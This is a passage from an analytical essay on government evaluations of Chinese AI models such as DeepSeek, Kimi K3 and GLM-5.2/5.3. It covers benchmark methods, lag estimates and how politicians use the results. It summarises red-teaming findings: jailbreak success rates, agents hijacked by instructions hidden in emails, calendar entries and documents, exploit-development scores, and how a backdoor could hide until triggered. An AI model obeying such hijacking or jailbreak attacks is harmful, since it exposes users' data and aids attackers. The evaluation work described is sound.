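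American models did not dominate every part of the market. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks, according to Ticong, about 25% more than gpt-oss in its first month. NIST listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, but also warned that downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Together, these claims let the department present DeepSeek as both a failure and a threat. Both can be true because DeepSeek had few users before R1.

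The evidence for Lutnick's warning about foreign AI is weaker still. CAISI tested only Chinese and American models, and it traced none of the security problems to DeepSeek's nationality. In his post on X, Lutnick also wrote that letting adversaries "control AI" posed serious risks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on computers that DeepSeek didn't control, so the report couldn't show what DeepSeek might do if it had such control. The results support the narrower advice that a business shouldn't give one of these models access to email or passwords without adding safeguards.

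The evaluation gave OpenAI and Anthropic a government document in which their products beat those of DeepSeek, a cheap competitor. Politicians could also use it, and Axios quoted a Republican congressman who hoped it would help pass a ban on DeepSeek on government devices.

### The "hit piece" charge

The angriest criticism came from Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models. His *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford disclosed that he has an interest in the matter. He is known for "uncensored" models, which refuse few or no requests, so he is unlikely to see a lack of refusals as a defect.

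Hartford's main point was that CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or data theft in DeepSeek's weights. That is true, and worth saying to people who had concluded from the report that downloading the model would let China spy on them. But CAISI's headline findings hadn't accused DeepSeek of any of those things. Ordinary benchmarks are also a poor way to look for a backdoor, since a model with one could behave normally until it received a secret trigger.

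He also accused NIST of blurring three ways to use DeepSeek. People who use the company's own app send data to servers in China, those who run the weights on their own computer don't, and with a third-party host, privacy depends on the host. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, had warned in April about the app sending users' data to China. That warning doesn't apply to the downloaded weights that CAISI tested, but a reader who had heard about the app could easily take "security shortcomings" in NIST's announcement to mean spying.

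Hartford invited readers to run the model at home with a network monitor and see that it sent nothing out. That is a good test for a chatbot with no tools, but it wouldn't detect the problem CAISI had measured. An agent needs access to email or the internet to do its job, and an outsider who hijacks it, even one with no connection to DeepSeek or China, can use that access to steal the owner's data.

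Some of his objections were mistaken. He wrote that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models, but it had included gpt-oss. He also complained that CAISI gave no method for its claim about cost per token, but the claim was about the cost of completing tasks, and the report explained why CAISI had paired V3.1 with a smaller American model. His broader point about comparisons still has some merit, because one open American model is a small sample, and Cisco's results for Llama 3.1 suggest that including it could have made DeepSeek look less unusual.

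Testing downloaded weights raises a similar problem. CAISI could run DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss on its own computers, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't let anyone download GPT-5 or Opus 4. Companies can add filters to a hosted model that don't come with downloaded weights, so part of the gap could come from comparing a finished service with bare weights. The comparison is still useful to customers who download DeepSeek, but it is less informative about DeepSeek's own hosted service. Response times also depend on the set-up, so another customer may not see the 1.7-second average that Ticong reports for DeepSeek, against 1.2 seconds for the American leaders.

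Hartford was right that outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks. CAISI had a reason to keep some questions private, since developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. But this means critics have to trust a government unit on the very results where they suspect bias. They can check the other results more easily than most launch claims, because AgentDojo is public and DeepSeek can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

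He also objected that CAISI hadn't tested American models for American bias. It measured agreement with the Chinese government's claims, so a model could score low while repeating Washington's. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an academic paper, compared the model with o3-mini-high using neutral questions based on Chinese-language news, in three language versions. News coverage is a broader source of questions than a list of disputed topics, but the paper also looked for bias in favour of China and against the United States. A balanced test would need a matching list of misleading American claims, and CAISI is unlikely to write one because it is part of the Commerce Department.

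The bias Hartford alleges can't account for the security results. A government that wanted to embarrass DeepSeek would find it hard to turn a small difference in jailbreak resistance into 94% against 8% just by choosing the rivals and the headlines. Hartford accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained American ones, which he attributed to DeepSeek's smaller spending on safety. He advised developers to test any model for weaknesses and use a second model to filter prompts and answers, much the same precautions that a buyer who fully accepted CAISI's security findings would take.

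### Replies and repeat tests

Beijing doesn't appear to have answered the CAISI report directly. *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025) describes an earlier response to a different accusation. In June 2025, after Reuters reported that DeepSeek was helping China's military, a Defence Ministry spokesman objected to "slander and smear" but offered no test results.

The Chinese technology company Huawei had worked with Zhejiang University on DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If the claim holds up, outsiders could repair R1's weakness with more training because DeepSeek had released the weights. It would also undercut Lutnick's argument, since the safer model also came from China.

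*Security Stress Test*, a paper by outside researchers, found that DeepSeek hadn't fixed the problem in a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request the researchers made directly, including requests about weapons and cyberattacks, but jailbreaks that required little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One of them was a public jailbreak written for the previous model, and it worked without changes.

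## Later government evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published five more assessments of Chinese models over the following year, and most read quite differently from the DeepSeek report. NIST had announced that report under a title ending in "Finds Shortcomings and Risks" and had quoted the Commerce Secretary on American dominance. The announcements from December 2025 to July 2026 have plain titles, quote no politicians and include some results that a Chinese developer would want to publicize. From May 2026, CAISI also matched Chinese models with older American ones, which lets readers see how many months the Chinese models trail.

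### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that month, and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time. It scored 93.1% on one set of competition mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. But it solved only 40% of the Cybench hacking puzzles, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5 and 49.5% for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

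CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That is fair for Cybench, where the two models tied, but on CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%.

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking was the last of these reports to cover politics and popularity. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warned readers not to compare these scores with those in the DeepSeek report because it had since enlarged its set of questions. It also noted that people had downloaded the model less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss in the first month. CAISI still wrote, in a more respectful tone than Lutnick's, that the release signalled "growing depth in the PRC's AI sector".

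In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested ability and cost but not safeguards, so it didn't examine the model's weakness to old jailbreaks, which outside researchers documented. These were the main scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
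| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

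V4's hacking score is an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the puzzles. CAISI concluded that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and lagged behind the American frontier by about 8 months.

### How CAISI got to 8 months

CAISI first had to turn all these scores into one number per model. It borrowed from item response theory, a method for marking exams in which an examiner estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. CAISI treated the models as students and the tasks as questions. In the simplest version of the theory, which CAISI used, a model's chance of solving a task is:

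success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because tasks differ only in difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the actual successes and failures, which here came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Because the method accounts for each task's difficulty, it can place models on the same scale even if they didn't all take the same tests.

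The benchmarks covered five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI gave each domain equal weight and divided that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. If all benchmarks had counted equally, three similar mathematics competitions would have had three times the weight of one hacking test.

The weights matter because V4 was weakest in domains with few benchmarks. In a plain average of the nine scores in the table, V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 14 points. Averaging within each domain first, and then across the five domains, widens the gap to 20 points. CAISI's calculation is more elaborate, but its weights also widen the gap.

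CAISI reported abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. This 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's (10^1.15). If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. The gap in success rates is much smaller on easy tasks, with GPT-5.5 solving about 99% when V4 solves 90%.

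GPT-5.5's odds of success on a whole benchmark can be much less than fourteen times V4's. On PortBench, for example, the table shows that they were only about 4.5 times as high. The main reason is probably that a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 solves a third of the tasks 99% of the time, another third half the time and the rest 1% of the time, for an average of 50%. With fourteen times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would average 69%, and its overall odds would be just 2.2 times V4's. A customer with a similar mixture of work would notice a much smaller difference than "fourteen times" suggests.

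To get from points to months, CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date. It then used least squares, a standard way of fitting a line to data, to draw one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. V4's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier, and the American trend line ran roughly 8 months ahead of the Chinese one. The general rule is:

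lag in months = gap in points ÷ points the leaders gain per month

V4 and GPT-5.5 both came out in April 2026. If American models had gained 460 points in the 8 months since GPT-5, they were gaining about 58 points a month. CAISI gave V4's score a margin of 28 points either way, equal to about two weeks of progress at that rate.

That makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because American progress wasn't steady. Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 999, so the leaders gained more than half of the 460 points in about the last two months. A lag in months is therefore a poor measure of how much better the newest model is. V4's results also varied widely by subject, which a single score can't show. It did better than Opus 4.6 in mathematics, so it reached that model's level there at most two months later, but in hacking it only tied with GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap American model.

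### DeepSeek's scores against CAISI's

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, about two months behind the frontier rather than the eight CAISI estimated. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, one of the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, and got the same result. It didn't accuse the company of inflating its scores. The estimates differ mostly because CAISI and DeepSeek chose different benchmarks.

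V4 scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, against 96% for GPT-5.5. The best models now answer nearly all of these questions correctly, so their scores can't differ by much. On PortBench, which requires a model to write a working program that passes hidden checks, V4 scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5. Scores on this benchmark have far more room to differ.

PortBench is also one of CAISI's private benchmarks, so developers can't have trained on it. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench but by only 7 on SWE-bench Verified, which also tests programming but is public. V4 may have done better there because it had learned from the public problems or very similar ones. But Opus 4.6 shows a milder version of the same pattern, trailing by 18 points on PortBench and 2 on SWE-bench Verified. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Some of the gap probably reflects V4's real weakness at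 long tasks that require using tools.

A customer who wants answers to science questions could reasonably give more weight to DeepSeek's figures, while one who wants an agent to rewrite old software should look at CAISI's. Neither set of benchmarks is a neutral sample of the work people do.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop those on which V4 did well. Yet the chart it used to explain the disagreement shows benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen in one half and, in the other, CAISI benchmarks on which V4 trails American models. CAISI labelled both halves accurately, and a chart meant to explain a discrepancy will naturally show where the results diverge. But someone who saw only the chart could easily miss that V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's full table.

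The advance commitment protects the overall score from selective reporting, but it doesn't protect the chart. Outsiders also have to trust that CAISI made the commitment. CAISI could let them check by publishing its list of benchmarks before a model comes out, or a hash of the list if it wants to keep the names secret.

### A mixed verdict on GLM-5.2

Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, had investors as well as customers to impress. It sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by mid-July its market value had risen from $7 billion to about $65 billion. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million. These figures come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model released in June.

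CAISI compared its own findings with Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but GLM-5.2 scored only 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6. CAISI judged the model's overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

CAISI recorded that Z.ai had published no benchmark results for hacking, hijacking or safeguards. According to the theory of voluntary disclosure, buyers should take silence as a sign of a bad score, but that would have misled them about hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist attack for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long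 as the closed American ones. Z.ai may have published no hijacking results because it never ran such a test, or because it thought its customers didn't care.

The results on misuse were less consistent. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without a stated malicious purpose, so a criminal could get help by leaving out the reason for the request.

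GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, without checking whether the answers were correct, so the test can't show how much the answers would help someone build a weapon.

In its summary, CAISI (2026) called these safeguard and security results "mixed" and listed GLM-5.2's relative strength against hijacking and jailbreaks among the key findings. The equivalent 2025 summary contained almost nothing favourable to DeepSeek.

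### Kimi K3 and the single benchmark

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking skill (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they called the results preliminary.

Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated corporate network. GLM-5.2 averaged 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 in UK AISI's April results, so Kimi K3 was about level on this test with an American model five months older. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

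The other main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack. At the final stage, the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never reached that stage, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

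Those American models averaged 76.2%, but Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, pointed out that the institutes hadn't named them. They were evidently newer or stronger than the models in the GLM-5.2 report, published the week before, in which Mythos Preview had the top score of 57.2%. Kimi K3 was 44 points behind the unnamed models but only about 6 behind Opus 4.8, an American model that anyone could buy, which scored 38.1% in the GLM-5.2 report. Without the unnamed models' names and release dates, outsiders can't tell how many months the 44-point gap represents.

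The 6-point gap between Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 is approximate. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment, a difference about half as large as that gap. Small differences between reports may therefore come from the test set-up.

The institutes also gave Kimi K3 an overall hacking score on the same kind of scale that CAISI had used for V4. Every other model's score combined several kinds of hacking task, but Kimi K3's came from ExploitBench alone. The institutes disclosed this and gave the score a wider margin of error, but that margin can't fully account for a model being unusually good or bad at attacking one piece of software. In the GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57% to 41%, but GPT-5.5 won on the hacking puzzles by 71% to 66%, so an overall score based on either test alone would have ranked the two models in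 the wrong order for the other.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why the model does well on general benchmarks but badly at hacking. An American official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Kimi K3 would have learned little about advanced hacking from Fable's answers. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but they would look much the same if Moonshot had just spent less effort on hacking.

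### Eight months, or four to seven?

UK AISI has also estimated the lag, but only for hacking. It compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, although the two open-weight models it tested were both Chinese. AISI mainly wants to know how long defenders have before attackers can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts that time at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

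The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier. AISI trusted the second comparison less because it used only a few simulated networks. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it hadn't tuned its set-up to get the most out of them.

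| Tester | Chinese model | What it measured | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | Five domains | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
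| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

CAISI and UK AISI agree closely where they measured the same thing. Both found GLM-5.2's hacking skill similar to Opus 4.6's. Differences in model and subject explain most of the apparent conflict between "8 months" and "4 to 7 months".

CAISI's two overall figures are harder to compare because the tests changed between them. CAISI dropped abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest areas, and added ExploitBench. With a different set of tests, V4 might also have been rated less than 8 months behind, so the two months that Chinese developers seem to have gained on American ones between April and June may partly reflect the choice of tests. GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other on the seven non-hacking benchmarks used for both. GLM-5.2 did better on hacking puzzles, at 39% against roughly 32%, which explains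 part of its higher placing.

Price also matters to defenders, and a lag measured in months leaves it out. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4. An attacker could run V4 about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. The extra attempts would help with a step that V4 completes occasionally, but not with one it can never complete. The estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so the real costs may differ.

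### GLM-5.3

The newest Chinese model on NIST's list of CAISI publications is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the model has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributed all the improvement to further training. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety evaluations and strengthen the model's security.

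Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI, in an assessment published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. They work for Anthropic and added their own tests. In those tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. If those figures are right, Z.ai's two-week delay achieved little against simple attacks. But Anthropic chose the attacks, competes with Z.ai and was about to sell shares on the strength of its reputation for safeguards.

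On 30 October, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation showing that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This result, from a country with no model in the comparison, supports the finding about GLM-5.3's ability but not Anthropic's comparison of safeguards.

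In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. This lag is longer than the 4 months implied by CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, even though GLM-5.3 is the better model. Epoch AI used a different index. Closed models had also improved unusually fast that spring, so a Chinese developer could make rapid progress and still fall further behind.

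### Do the reports promote American AI?

CAISI's finding on V4's cost is the best evidence that it doesn't publish only what suits American companies. In 2025, it found V3.1 more expensive to use than GPT-5 mini. For V4, CAISI looked for an American model with similar ability and a similar price per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

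The range is wide partly because the two companies priced new input, previously processed input and output differently. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input ($1.74 per million tokens against $0.75), but less for output ($3.48 against $4.50) and far less for input the model had already processed (1.45 cents against 7.5 cents). An agent that rereads a million tokens and writes 50,000 would cost about 19 cents with V4 and 30 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. If the million tokens were all new, it would cost $1.91 with V4 and 98 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

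CAISI headed this result with the claim that V4 "costs less than other models of similar capability", although the comparison was with only one American model. The 2025 heading on cost had the same fault, but this time the exaggeration favoured DeepSeek, which suggests careless headings more than national bias.

CAISI's test methods give more reason for caution. For the tests of hacking and other abilities in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used versions of the American models without their system-level safeguards, the filters that developers place around a model, but left the models' trained refusals in place. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 also used American models without these filters. This is a sensible way to test which country's developers can build the more capable model, because otherwise a refusal would count as a failure.

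However, the public can't use the American models in that form. A criminal choosing a tool would compare GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, with an American model whose filters are on. The published ability scores don't show the gap between these two, which is probably smaller than the headline gap and might favour GLM-5.2. CAISI turned the filters on for its safeguard tests, and both reports state which configuration the testers used, but a reader who sees only a chart of hacking scores may assume it shows the models as sold.

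Some of CAISI's choices helped the Chinese models. In the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai had recommended for GLM-5.2, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. It tested V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings. UK AISI also took part in the Kimi K3 assessment, which makes a purely American bias less likely, though the institute works closely with the American developers whose models performed better.

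The reports don't yet show how CAISI would handle a result that its superiors would strongly dislike. It has published individual results in which a US model lost, such as Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly outscoring GPT-5 on one mathematics test. But no Chinese model has come out ahead overall in any of these reports, so CAISI has not had to decide whether to announce such a result.

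## How the evaluations are used in arguments about a race with China

Kimi K3 brought CAISI closer to such a result than any earlier Chinese model had. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that within a day of its release in July 2026, the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). A week later, CAISI and UK AISI reported that it was far behind at hacking. Two influential Americans each cited one of these results and drew opposite conclusions.

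### Alarm and triumph over one model

David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the release "concerning". He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and warned that this is "how you lose the AI race".

After the hacking assessment came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models". He explained the lead by calling the United States "home to the greatest innovators and technologists the world has ever seen".

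This was closer to the evidence than Lutnick's 2025 claim that American AI "dominates", but it still overstated the finding. UK AISI and CAISI had tested only hacking, on a few benchmarks, and called the results preliminary. Lutnick also described the assessment as CAISI's and didn't mention the British institute.

His comparison with American models also left out what Kimi K3 could do. In April, the only model UK AISI had seen take over its simulated corporate network was Mythos Preview, which had been withheld from public release. By late July, four publicly released closed models had done the same. Kimi K3 did it once in ten attempts, days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download it, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. The higher success rate of American models doesn't make a small hospital with a poorly defended network any safer from Kimi K3.

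Estimates of Kimi K3's overall lag varied widely. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Mowshowitz estimated the gap at four months or more, and most likely six, in *On Kimi K3*.

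The date of the comparison also affects how long the American lead looks. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by a combined score, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The lead looks shortest just after a Chinese release and longest just after an American one, so a commentator can make it look longer or shorter by choosing the date.

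### What people want the lead to justify

A lag between two countries does not by itself determine what a government should do about it. People who broadly agree on its size have used it to argue for very different policies.

Sacks wants the United States to speed up. In June he put the U.S. lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In July he feared that the country could lose the race, but Axios noted that he still recommended the light regulation he had championed for years. The Next Web reported that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, agreed with him.

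American developers make similar arguments when they lobby. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It asked the government to shield developers from state AI laws and protect their freedom to train on copyrighted work, both of which would have helped OpenAI even without Chinese competition.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that if democracies had a clear lead over China, they might "spend" part of it on learning how models work inside before building much more powerful ones. He supported export controls on chips to preserve that lead. In January 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he had already argued that the mixture of chips DeepSeek owned showed the controls were working, and called for stronger enforcement. Export controls would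 also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

Anthropic still favoured slower releases in June 2026, when it proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Axios suggested that Sacks's post about Kimi K3 could be read as a direct response.

The lag can't show whether the chip controls work. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the advanced chips and the data to compete at the frontier. But the analyst Paul Triolo pointed out to Fortune (2026) that the Chinese company Meituan had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on Chinese-made chips, which he said would have been "inconceivable" when the controls began in October 2022.

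Some experts thought at the time that the controls put America at least three years ahead, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). The lead has since shrunk to months, but whether that means the controls failed depends on how far behind Chinese developers would be without them. A six-month lag is a success if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up by now, but if they would have been six months behind anyway, the controls have achieved nothing.

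The size of the lag matters for some decisions, such as whether to pass a law that delays American releases. If American developers lead by six months and the law delays each of their releases by 30 days, the lead drops to five months and stays there, because every release is late by the same amount. If the lead is only three weeks, the same delay puts Chinese models ahead. A legislator considering such a law would therefore want to know whether Fedasiuk or Mowshowitz was right. The delay would harm research less than sales, since a developer could keep using the model internally while the government tested it.

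### The 72-hour proposal

A month before Kimi K3 appeared, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, objected to judging Chinese AI by how far it is behind American AI. *Red Lines* (2026) argued that such comparisons breed complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it narrows. CNAS would rather ask whether a Chinese model can do a specific dangerous task, such as carrying out a cyberattack by itself.

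Its main proposal was that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of release. *Red Lines* sets out the details:

- CAISI would use a standard set of tests, including at least hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship.
- The department would announce in advance which developers and models it planned to cover.
- Officials would get any classified findings within 96 hours.
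- Congress would provide $10–20 million a year for the work.

A standard set of tests would make it harder for officials to choose the ones that make a Chinese model look bad. But the 72-hour deadline is very short. CAISI and UK AISI spent seven days on Kimi K3 and could still run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each took about a month. A 72-hour report would probably contain the quickest tests, with few repeated attempts, and journalists would quote it more than any fuller report that followed.

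CNAS had anticipated this objection, arguing that even a preliminary evaluation would be better than none. It complained that the department had published only three assessments by June, each weeks or months after CAISI had finished the work, "ceding the public narrative to the Chinese developers". Faster publication would help businesses choosing a model that week, but the wording shows that CNAS also wanted the assessments to compete with Chinese publicity.

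CNAS read too much into CAISI's results when it wrote that Chinese models were becoming more aligned with Communist Party ideology "with each newer, better model". Its evidence was that DeepSeek's R1 repeated 9.3% of the party's talking points in Chinese and the May 2025 update repeated 25.7%. But in the same CAISI evaluation, V3.1, which DeepSeek released that August, repeated only 12%.

### Chinese uses of the numbers

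Chinese media have quoted American figures to make the opposite point from Lutnick's. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%, "the lowest on record". The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the American company Bloomberg. Its analysts had put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

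China Daily was less boastful than Lutnick. It quoted Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, who said Chinese models were weaker at difficult reasoning and at using software tools. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, said China still had to catch up in advanced chips and the basic design of AI systems.

Chinese commentators have read American warnings about Chinese AI partly as lobbying and partly as praise. In September, the website Huxiu carried a translation of the CNAS report from the journal *Wenhua Zongheng*. In the preface, the translator wrote that the report's various "security threats" served to lobby the American state to suppress China, but did not dispute particular test results. The headline of *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) presented the report as a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing ground on two fronts. CNAS had described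 China's abilities in order to alarm Washington, but the description could also flatter readers in China. The translation omits the report's discussion of censorship and ideology, which comes between biological weapons and economics.

Chinese officials also describe the abilities of American models as a threat. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, named Claude and GPT in September as examples of AI that could make it easier to find and exploit software flaws, ABC News reported. His warning resembled the ones Anthropic gave when it withheld Mythos Preview.

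Chinese tests of American models have received less attention. *Red Lines* describes two benchmarks, ChineseSafe and ChiSafetyBench, in which models label text as safe or unsafe under Chinese regulations. OpenAI's GPT-4o did well and DeepSeek-R1 did much better. CNAS attributed GPT-4o's score to bias in its Chinese training data and in the tests, and R1's to deliberate alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. R1's higher score may justify a different explanation, but the benchmarks can't establish what its developers intended. They measure how well a model recognises what Beijing forbids, much as CAISI's questions measure whether a model repeats claims that CAISI considers misleading.

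*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities began building a state-led safety benchmark in July, covering problems such as data leaks and invented answers. The benchmark could eventually lead to a Chinese counterpart to CAISI's reports.

Chinese developers currently publish little to compare with those reports. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31, nine of which had results by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately, but because they publish so few results, foreign customers depend on American and British testers, and on rivals such as Anthropic, for most of what they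 know about these models' safety.

### How 3% and eight months can both be true

CAISI estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 was about 8 months behind, whereas the Chinese newspaper reported a gap of 3% in October. The models and dates differ, but a gap in months and a gap in percent could give equally different impressions of the same model on the same day.

A percentage gap compares scores, and a lag compares dates. If the leading models improve steadily, the two are related like this:

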